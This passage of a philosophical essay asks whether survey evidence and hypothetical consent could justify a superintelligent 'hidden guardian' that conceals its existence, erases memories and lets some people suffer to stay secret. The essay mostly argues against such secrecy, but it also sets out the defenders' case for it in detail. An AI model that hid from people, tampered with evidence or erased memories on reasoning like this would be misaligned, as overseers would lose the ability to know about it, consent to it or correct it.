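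De Brigard attributes his results to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the situation one is already in. On his account, people stay out of Nozick's machine and stay inside the one in his own scenario because they don't want to abandon the life they have. So he thinks people's reluctance to enter the machine shouldn't be treated as evidence that they value being in touch with reality.

The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard's story turns status quo bias in favour of the machine rather than removing it. Even so, about half of the students who were told nothing about their real life chose to leave the machine. They were willing to give up everything they had known for a life with little to recommend it except that it was real.

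### Happiness, reality and other people

Weijers tried to make the choice more neutral. In his story, a stranger called Boris finds out that he has spent half of his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, and he will not remember choosing. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55% of the students chose the machine.

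That is about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's story. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to having people choose for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality.

Rowland objected that Weijers's machine offered a much happier life. Someone might think that reality matters but that this much extra happiness matters more. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

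The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. This is a flaw, but it probably made little difference, because Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it didn't matter which life Boris chose.

Much of what people value in reality may be the company of others. In another of Weijers's experiments, 42% of 140 Americans thought it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in an experience machine. Another 101 people read a version in which all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% of them thought so. In both versions, the machine provided imitations of family and friends.

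These studies suggest that most people prefer a real life to an equally pleasant illusion, but that many would accept an illusion if it made them much happier or let them keep a life they know. A hidden guardian would not separate people from their families, so wanting real company is no reason to reject one. But people would give up a true understanding of their lives, and perhaps some control over them.

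### Choosing to stay and choosing to forget

Everyone in these studies learned the truth before choosing. Mr Smith explains that the world is an illusion, then offers to remove the memory. The results are therefore evidence about what informed people would choose, which the argument for a hidden guardian depends on. They also fit the idea of an AI that reveals itself and then erases the memory of anyone who would rather not know.

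However, De Brigard's students could not choose to stay and remember. Some who stayed may have wanted only to keep the life they knew, and accepted forgetting because it came with that life. Under a guardian, people could keep their homes, jobs and friends and still know that it existed. The study can't show how many of those who stayed would have preferred this.

A defender could reply that knowing would spoil the life they had kept. This is plausible in De Brigard's story, because the person's friends would turn out to be part of a computer program. It is less plausible for a guardian, since the friends are real. People can also enjoy an artificial world without being deceived. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, discusses virtual worlds such as Second Life, whose users find meaning in simulated experiences while knowing that they are sitting at a computer.

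Status quo bias also means that people's answers could depend on whether the guardian already exists. If Mr Smith revealed that a guardian had protected humanity for centuries, people's attachment to their present lives would favour keeping it, but if he asked whether to build one, the same attachment would count against it. A poll could therefore find a majority for keeping a guardian among people who would have voted against creating it.

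### Greene's argument for not finding out

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene argues that humanity as a whole should avoid finding out whether it lives in a computer simulation. Greene starts from an argument published by Nick Bostrom in 2003, which concludes that at least one of three things is probably true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of the civilisations that can run them want to, or we are probably living in one.

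A group of physicists has proposed looking for signs of a simulation in the energies of cosmic rays. Greene thinks this could be dangerous, for the following reasons:

1. If we are in a simulation, its creators may well be using it for research into how history would have gone under different conditions.
2. If we discovered that we were simulated, and this changed the course of events, the simulation might no longer be useful for that research.
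3. Programmers usually find it simpler and safer to stop a faulty program than to repair it while it runs, so the creators might shut our world down.
4. A test that found nothing would tell us very little, because a good enough simulation would look exactly like an unsimulated world.

He compares the test to finding out whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. We can write the comparison as a sum:

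value of the test = (1 − s) × B + s × (K − t × L)

Here s is the chance that the test reveals a simulation, B is the value of finding nothing, K is the value of knowing that we are simulated, t is the chance that the creators would then shut us down, and L is the loss if they did. Since B is close to zero, the test is worth doing only if K is greater than t × L. This holds however small s is, so doubting that we live in a simulation is not enough to justify the test. If a shutdown would be a million times worse than the knowledge would be good, even a one-in-a-million chance of one would cancel the benefit.

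Some people object that Greene's argument is a version of Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is supposed to justify believing in God. Greene replies that he uses only finite values, so his argument depends on ordinary estimates that people can dispute.

The main objection concerns the estimated chance of a shutdown. Greene also made his case in the *New York Times*. Alexander (2019) replied in *Don't Fear The Simulators* that creators who watched us closely enough to notice our discovery would also have read the newspaper. They would know about the experiment years in advance and could fake its results. They would also probably have run many other simulations whose inhabitants had the same idea. Greene could answer that the creators may not be watching, and that an automatic check might stop any simulation that goes off course. But his argument would then depend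 on a guess about how the creators write their software.

A defender of the hidden guardian could adapt Greene's argument by supposing that the guardian would stop protecting people if they discovered it. An informed public would then have a practical reason not to look, even if it felt no reluctance to know. But the danger would come from the guardian's own policy, which people might reasonably ask it to change. Alexander's objection also applies, because a superintelligence that wanted to stay hidden could tamper with the evidence and would not need people to agree not to search.

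Greene's proposal is also much more open than a hidden guardian would be. He asks scientists not to run a test and gives his reasons in public, where anyone can reject them. People who followed his advice would still know that they might be living in a simulation, and they could change their minds and run the test later.

### What polls about superintelligence show

Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017), which accompanied his book, comes closer to asking about a hidden guardian. He asked readers which of his twelve futures they preferred, and one of the options was the protector god. He published the answers of the first 14,866 people. He also asked whether they wanted superintelligence at all, and who should be in control if it arrived.

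These respondents chose to take part. A random sample of the public this large would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but having many volunteers does not correct for differences between volunteers and everyone else. Suppose that 10% of the public favours the protector god, and that those people are twice as likely as others to answer a survey about AI. About 18% of respondents would then favour it, however many people responded.

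A sample like this can show which futures appeal most to people interested enough to answer, but not what share of the public would choose the protector god. The survey page linked to a short description of each future and referred readers to the book for a detailed discussion of the pros and cons. Someone who read only the description may not have considered that the AI would let people suffer to keep its existence secret. Preferring one of twelve futures also doesn't mean consenting to someone creating it.

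A more conventional poll surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible, and 73% wanted it to be slow and heavily regulated. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI and chose the questions, so different wording might have produced less lopsided results.

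The findings are about the development of AI, so they don't directly measure opinion about a hidden guardian. But the condition that a superhuman AI should be controllable is hard to reconcile with one that hides, because people can't control something they don't know exists. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations to decide the course of advanced AI, closely followed by national governments, and a hidden guardian would take that decision away from both.

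A defender of the hidden guardian could point out that many of these people objected to unsafe AI, and that proof of the guardian's benevolence would meet part of their condition. Another of their main reasons for opposing advanced AI was the fear that it would make humans feeble, which the protector god tries to avoid. These points are fair, but somebody would have to examine the proof. Respondents who knew more about AI also saw more benefits and more risks in it, and wanted tighter safeguards. This counts against the claim that an informed public would give up oversight altogether.

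### Really steering one's own life

The protector god preserves people's feeling of control, but Yudkowsky argues in *Free to Optimize* that this feeling may not be what people want. He describes two ways help from a much more powerful being could harm people. The help might be so thorough that their choices no longer affected what happened to them, or they might rely on it so heavily that they stopped making an effort.

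Secrecy could solve the second problem, since people who don't expect to be rescued will keep trying. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence might manage such a deception. He objects that people can have preferences about the world as well as about their own states of mind. One preference about the world may be "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". He compares this to wanting a love affair with a real person instead of a convincing puppet.

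He illustrates the first problem with money. An AI whose goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000 predicts that they will earn $999,750, so it gives them the missing $250. On one view, the person earned nearly all of the money. On another, their work made no difference, because the AI would have given them the full million if they had done nothing. A second AI that gave them $1,000,000 regardless of their earnings would leave them with $1,999,750, and every dollar they earned would add to their total. On the second view, this AI interferes less than the first even though it helps more.

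The protector god resembles the first AI whenever it is determined to secure a particular outcome. A diplomat might spend years preventing a war that the protector god would never have allowed, and wrongly believe that peace had depended on her. Much of what people did under Tegmark's AI would still matter, but they could not tell which of their achievements had made a difference.

It is uncertain how widely people share Yudkowsky's preference, but a change in the wording of Weijers's story offers a small clue. In the 2011 version, students read that people in the machine really made autonomous decisions, and just over 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. In the later version, people only felt as if they made such decisions, and 55% chose it. If really making one's own decisions mattered a great deal to the students, we might expect a larger drop. But the two groups were small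 enough that even this difference could be due to chance, and the students were deciding what was best for somebody else.

Yudkowsky himself suggests a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. He argues that people would pray to anything resembling a god, but they don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes. Gravity treats everyone alike, so they learn how it works and build accordingly. This is the superintelligence that fades into the background in *What I Think, If Not Why*. Unlike the protector god, it would not secretly adjust individual lives, and people who succeeded under its rules would have done so by their own efforts.

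Yudkowsky recalls that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. Even so, he wants the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would agree on after reflection, and to take its values from that instead of from him. A defender of the hidden guardian could accept this procedure and hope it favoured secrecy. But the AI would then have to take into account people's wish not to be fooled, and could not dismiss it on the ground that nobody would ever notice the deception.

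## Whether the evidence adds up to public consent

No public has agreed to a hidden guardian, so the argument from the surveys depends on hypothetical consent. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient, but philosophers dispute how much hypothetical consent can justify.

### Agreements that nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection in *The Original Position* (1973), a critique of Rawls. Rawls had asked which principles of justice people would choose if they temporarily knew nothing of their own talents, tastes and convictions. Dworkin replied that even if Rawls was right about their choice, it would not bind anyone else. A person who signs a contract gives others a reason to hold him to it, even if he has misjudged his own interests. A hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", so it gives no such reason.

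Suppose two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he will win. He would certainly have agreed to throw it in if someone had raised the possibility before the game. Dworkin argues that citing this imaginary agreement is only a way of pointing out that the rule is fair and sensible. If the player could show that it was not, the agreement would give him no further reason to accept it.

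What people know when they choose also matters. Someone who doesn't know her painting is valuable might have sold it for $100 on Monday. If she learns its value on Tuesday, it would be unfair for a court to make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Surveying people who haven't heard that Tegmark's guardian lets some people suffer is like asking the owner to sell on Monday.

Dworkin accepted some uses of imaginary choices. *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* (Clayton, 2015) notes that he used them in his own theory of justice. He also allowed, as an exception, that if a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one. The man's wishes favoured the transfusion at the time, so he lost nothing by not being consulted.

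A doctor treating an unconscious man is the most promising model for a hidden guardian, which can't consult people without revealing itself. But the doctor did not knock the man out, and when he wakes up he can find out what happened and complain. A hidden guardian itself keeps people from knowing about it, so they can't say whether they consent and can't complain later.

### Two reasons to ask for consent

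In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2017) explains why hypothetical consent seems to matter in some cases and not in others. He first answers the objection that it adds nothing to the justification for acting. For example, an unconscious patient would presumably agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, so her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself. Enoch replies that she might have agreed out of fear of death, obedience to doctors or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor could plausibly go ahead in every case, and the common factor is that she would have agreed.

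He then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it, and the other is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may give the transfusion to the patient who fears needles, but he is unsure about the Christian Scientist. Her refusal comes from a commitment she endorses and that is part of who she is, whereas the other patient may see his fear as something to overcome. Enoch adds that hiding the transfusion from him afterwards would be much less of a problem than hiding it from her.

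This helps a defender of secrecy because it suggests that concealment is less serious when people's objection is shallow. Hiding a guardian from people who would object only out of an unease they would like to lose would resemble hiding the transfusion from the anxious patient, while hiding it from people who would object because they care deeply about running their own lives would resemble hiding the transfusion from the Christian Scientist. The same test applies to people who would rather not know, who may be content with a choice they have thought about or may feel a dread they wish they could overcome. The surveys about death and a god-like entity recorded what people preferred, but not whether they were glad to have that preference.

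Enoch then distinguishes two reasons for asking someone's consent. The first, non-alienation, is that people should be able to live by their deepest commitments. The second, sovereignty, is that some decisions belong to a particular person, whatever that person decides. His example is a daughter who refuses to pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but it is his dinner, so he should decide.

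Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the first concern, because a doctor can ask whether a treatment fits what the patient cares about most. It can't satisfy the second, because if the father has decided to have salt, it makes no difference that he would have decided otherwise under other conditions. Enoch thinks sovereignty is extremely important in politics. He says a regime that suited everyone's deepest commitments but gave them no say would be "still very much a dictatorship", and he calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless".

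A hidden guardian that knew everyone's commitments and acted on them would be a regime of this kind. Enoch concedes that its fit with people's commitments would count in its favour, and he allows that hypothetical consent may make an act less wrong without making it permissible. If a large majority preferred not to know, concealment might therefore be less wrong, but the public would still not have authorised it.

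In another of Enoch's examples, an outsider who corrects an apparent slip in a composer's score may be respecting her authority over the music. If she is there insisting that it is not a mistake, the outsider might still change it out of loyalty to her deeper aims, but could not plausibly claim to be respecting her authority. A hidden guardian would never face this protest, because the composer would not know that anyone had changed the score.

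### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for applying hypothetical consent to AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a superintelligence should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we want to be. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

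The AI would extrapolate everybody's wishes in this way and act only where those wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example. If people would agree that they don't want a rogue AI to destroy them, but would still disagree about pizza toppings, the superintelligence should prevent the destruction and not intervene over the toppings.

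Yudkowsky describes three things that make an extrapolated wish less reliable:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is.
- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself. Someone who wouldn't want a banana if they had one, but would complain if they didn't, has a muddled wish.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

People could easily have muddled wishes about a guardian. Someone might be glad not to know about it, yet furious to discover that it had hidden from them.

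Some of Yudkowsky's remarks favour an AI that keeps its reasoning to itself, which it could do without hiding its existence. He guesses that people would be worse off if the AI argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He wants an AI that will "shut up and help". But he also expects people eventually to take over by voting directly, and they could not vote about an AI they had never heard of.

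Yudkowsky doesn't treat the result as consent either. He says it would have no moral authority and that he would not have to change his own opinions to match it. If the calculation favoured secrecy, we would know what an AI built this way would do, but Enoch's question of who had the right to decide would still be unanswered.

### One rule for everyone

The case for inferring consent is stronger if people cannot each decide for themselves. A clinic can tell one sister her genetic result and keep it from the other, but news of a guardian would spread. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people learn the secret, and each has a 1% chance of ever telling someone who doesn't know. The chance that all 700 keep quiet is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Even if only 100 people knew, the chance would be 37%.

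One rule must then cover everyone, and either disclosure or concealment will override some people's wishes. If most people would rather not know, concealment overrides fewer. A defender of secrecy who argues this way needs to claim only that an informed society would have to choose and would choose secrecy, not that everyone would agree to it.

| Share who would rather not know | People out of 1,000 whom concealment overrides | People out of 1,000 whom disclosure overrides |
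|---|---|---|
| 30% | 700 | 300 |
| 54%, as for a god-like entity | 460 | 540 |
| 90%, as for the date of one's death | 100 | 900 |

These figures treat every preference as equally strong. Let p be the share of people who would rather not know, d the harm that disclosure does to each of them, and w the harm that concealment does to each person who wants to know. Concealment does less harm overall when

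p × d > (1 − p) × w

If disclosure would harm 30% of people and concealment would harm the rest, concealment does less total harm only if the average harm to each person in the first group is more than 2.3 times the average harm to each person in the second. If the first group is 90% of people, concealment does less harm unless the average harm in the second group is more than nine times as large as in the first. Suppose disclosure would slightly upset 900 people, with a harm of 1 each, and concealment would do a harm of 10 to each of the other 100. The totals are 900 and 1,000, so disclosure does less harm. Concealment could well do that much more harm to a parent whose child the AI could have cured.

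Yudkowsky similarly wrote of his own proposal that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. He also suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future. He had second thoughts about building such rules into the AI from the start, because they might make its early mistakes hard to correct.

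Weighing harms this way can show which rule would do less damage, but the preference of 900 people isn't consent from the other 100. Nobody has measured d or w for a guardian, either.

These preferences may also depend on what people expect others to know. In the model by Cerrone and colleagues, a group of people who fear regret can settle into a stable pattern where everyone takes the safe option and never learns what they missed, or one where everyone takes the risk and finds out, even though each would choose the safe option alone. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people would rather not know about a guardian as long as nobody else did. If 43% of them changed their minds when they expected others to know, as in the lottery experiment, only 342 would still prefer ignorance, so the same public could produce a majority for either rule.

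The premise that the news can't be told to some people and kept from others is also weaker for a superintelligence than for a clinic. Tegmark's AI can erase memories, so it could presumably tell the 700 who want to know and erase the news from the minds of the other 300 whenever they heard it. The 700 would find that some of their friends never remembered being told, which would be strange and intrusive. But an AI that can keep a secret from all of humanity should be able to keep it from only those who don't want to know.

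### Painful news that nobody can use

Even if one rule must cover everyone, the surveys support secrecy only if learning about a guardian is like learning the date of one's death, which is painful to know and impossible to change. But many people might welcome a guardian, and they would be unable to influence it only if it ignored them.

Defenders have a good reply to the second point. A superintelligence that had worked out everyone's wishes, including their wishes about itself, would learn nothing from their requests, so people would have no use for knowing about it. This meets the objection of someone who wants to know only in order to ask for a cure, because the AI would already have taken that request into account.

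It doesn't work for every decision, because people have not yet formed all their wishes. Yudkowsky says that some of humanity's possible futures may depend on decisions people have not yet made, and he wants the AI to leave those options open and wait. How much power a guardian should have could well be one of these decisions, and people can't make it if they don't know there is a guardian.

Powerlessness could also lead people to prefer ignorance. Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) describes consent as both extremely important and often suspicious. It discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. If people preferred not to hear about a guardian because it would never listen to them, the guardian would have caused the preference it cited as consent.

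### From one's own future to who holds power

A woman does not give anyone power over her by declining to learn when she will die. To treat her answer as evidence about her view of a hidden guardian, we would have to assume she feels the same way about learning who controls her society.

A defender can reply that many people take little interest in who governs them, and that more than a third of Germans would not want to know who had informed on them to the Stasi. The defender can also cite *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, in which the philosopher James Stacey Taylor argues against the common view that ignorance or false beliefs make people's decisions less autonomous. If he is right, someone who takes a job without knowing that an AI watches over her has still chosen it autonomously.

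But this concerns her authority over her own career, and the guardian also has power over everyone else. Taylor says his argument does not rule out reasons to give people access to information. A citizen who ignores politics still knows that there is a government, and can start paying attention when it does something she dislikes. The reply works only for people who know that a guardian exists and would rather not follow what it does.

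### Deciding for the minority

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people really would choose concealment. It may seem unfair to let the other 100 stop them. Majorities often decide for minorities, and they sometimes decide to keep secrets, such as military plans.

One critic worried that a majority might use Yudkowsky's proposal to coerce individuals. Yudkowsky asked whether the critic would want a small minority to impose its idea of an inalienable right on people who did not share it. He accepted that 80% of humanity might in principle vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He thought programmers could guard against this with a final check that could stop the AI, but that they would be taking over the world themselves if they fixed the outcome in advance.

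This is a good reply to anyone who wants to give every minority a veto, but it doesn't justify a hidden guardian. People who lose a vote about military secrets know that the secrets exist and can campaign to win the next vote, whereas the 100 people in the example would not know there had been anything to vote on.

The minority might also win under Yudkowsky's proposal. According to Arbital, a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to protect them, because few other people would gain much from hurting them. People who strongly objected to living under a deception could win in the same way if the majority only mildly preferred ignorance. At most, then, a majority could openly decide to keep some details of a known guardian's work secret.

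### Which choice people can reverse

It may seem that disclosure is irreversible and that an AI in doubt should therefore stay hidden, since a hidden guardian can reveal itself at any time but people can't forget one they have heard about. Yudkowsky reasons similarly about a different choice. He would start with a process that gives weight to humanity's collective wishes, because it could later hand decisions over to individuals, while a process based on individuals could never become collective.

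This is a strong argument for delay, perhaps while the AI works out how to break the news gently. It is a much weaker argument for permanent secrecy, because Spaniards could reopen the past themselves, whereas only the AI could end the secrecy.

The AI might end the secrecy without anyone asking. Yudkowsky hopes that an AI following his proposal would change its rules as soon as it predicted that people would later be horrified by them. A guardian could therefore promise to reveal itself once an informed public would no longer agree to its secrecy. But the public could not check this promise any more than a promise to reappear after 30 years, and it could not end the secrecy itself.

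### Agreeing and then forgetting

Consent to secrecy has another difficulty, because people must know about the guardian to agree but must not know about it afterwards. An AI could try to get around this in three ways.

The AI could tell everyone the truth, including the drawbacks, and then erase the memories of those who agreed. Dworkin's objection would not apply to these people, because their agreement would be real. This is the defender's best answer, and it succeeds for them, at least at the time they agree. But they could not change their minds later, and their agreement would not cover anyone who refused or was born afterwards. Asking everyone would also make the surveys unnecessary, because the AI would have their actual answers.

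Another possibility is to inform only a few people. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the future the AI was about to create and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests that the judge, a volunteer, might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no other information gets out. A larger jury would represent the public better. If 90 of 100 randomly chosen jurors agreed to secrecy, the AI could infer that roughly 83% to 94% of the public would too. That would be excellent evidence of what people want, but only the jurors would have consented.

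Finally, the AI could predict everyone's answer without telling anybody. Yudkowsky discusses the worry that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person, in which case the AI would have told someone after all. He thinks rougher predictions might be enough for a whole population. But even perfect predictions would give only hypothetical consent, which on Enoch's account can't replace a decision that belongs to the public.

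### A study that would measure the preference

Researchers could measure people's preferences about a guardian much more directly than the existing surveys do. They could start with a random sample of 2,000 adults. Everyone would read about an imaginary guardian, including the suffering it allows and the technology it holds back, and answer questions to check that they had understood. The researchers would vary three details at random:

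- whether the guardian already exists or somebody proposes to build it
- whether it responds to requests from people who know about it
- whether other people would know about it

This makes eight versions of the story, with 250 readers each. To see the effect of any one detail, the researchers would compare two groups of 1,000 readers, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points.

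Respondents would then choose between four arrangements. The guardian could hide from everyone, keep quiet but answer truthfully when asked, announce its existence but reveal what it had done in someone's life only on request, or tell everybody everything. Offering these options would help separate people who want to be left alone from people who want nobody to know, which a simple question about wanting to know can't do. Respondents would also rate the strength of their preference and say whether they wished they felt differently and whether a majority may decide for everyone. Four weeks later they would answer again, as participants did in the study by Ho and colleagues, to show whether their preferences had lasted.

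A second part would test behaviour with an online game played for money over two weeks. Beforehand, the players would agree that the researchers could withhold some information until the end, and would say whether they would accept secret help. In half of the groups, a program would secretly correct some of the players' mistakes but leave others uncorrected to avoid detection, even when this cost a player money. Halfway through, the researchers would tell every group that it might have such a program, and the players could choose whether to find out. In some groups, each choice would affect only the player who made it. In others, if one player chose to find out, everyone in the group would find out, much as in the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues.

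Players could give up part of their winnings to find out or to remain ignorant. These payments would give rough estimates of w and d for the program. At the end, the researchers would tell everyone the truth and ask whether they approved of the secret help. They could then compare each person's opinion of secret help before receiving it and after discovering it.

The results would favour concealment if most people who understood the costs chose it over a guardian that answered truthfully when asked, still chose it a month later, and approved of the program even after learning that it had let them lose money. If people preferred not to know only when the guardian ignored requests, this would suggest they were reacting to their powerlessness. The game would be much milder than living with a real guardian, because the players would know that the secrecy would end after two weeks.
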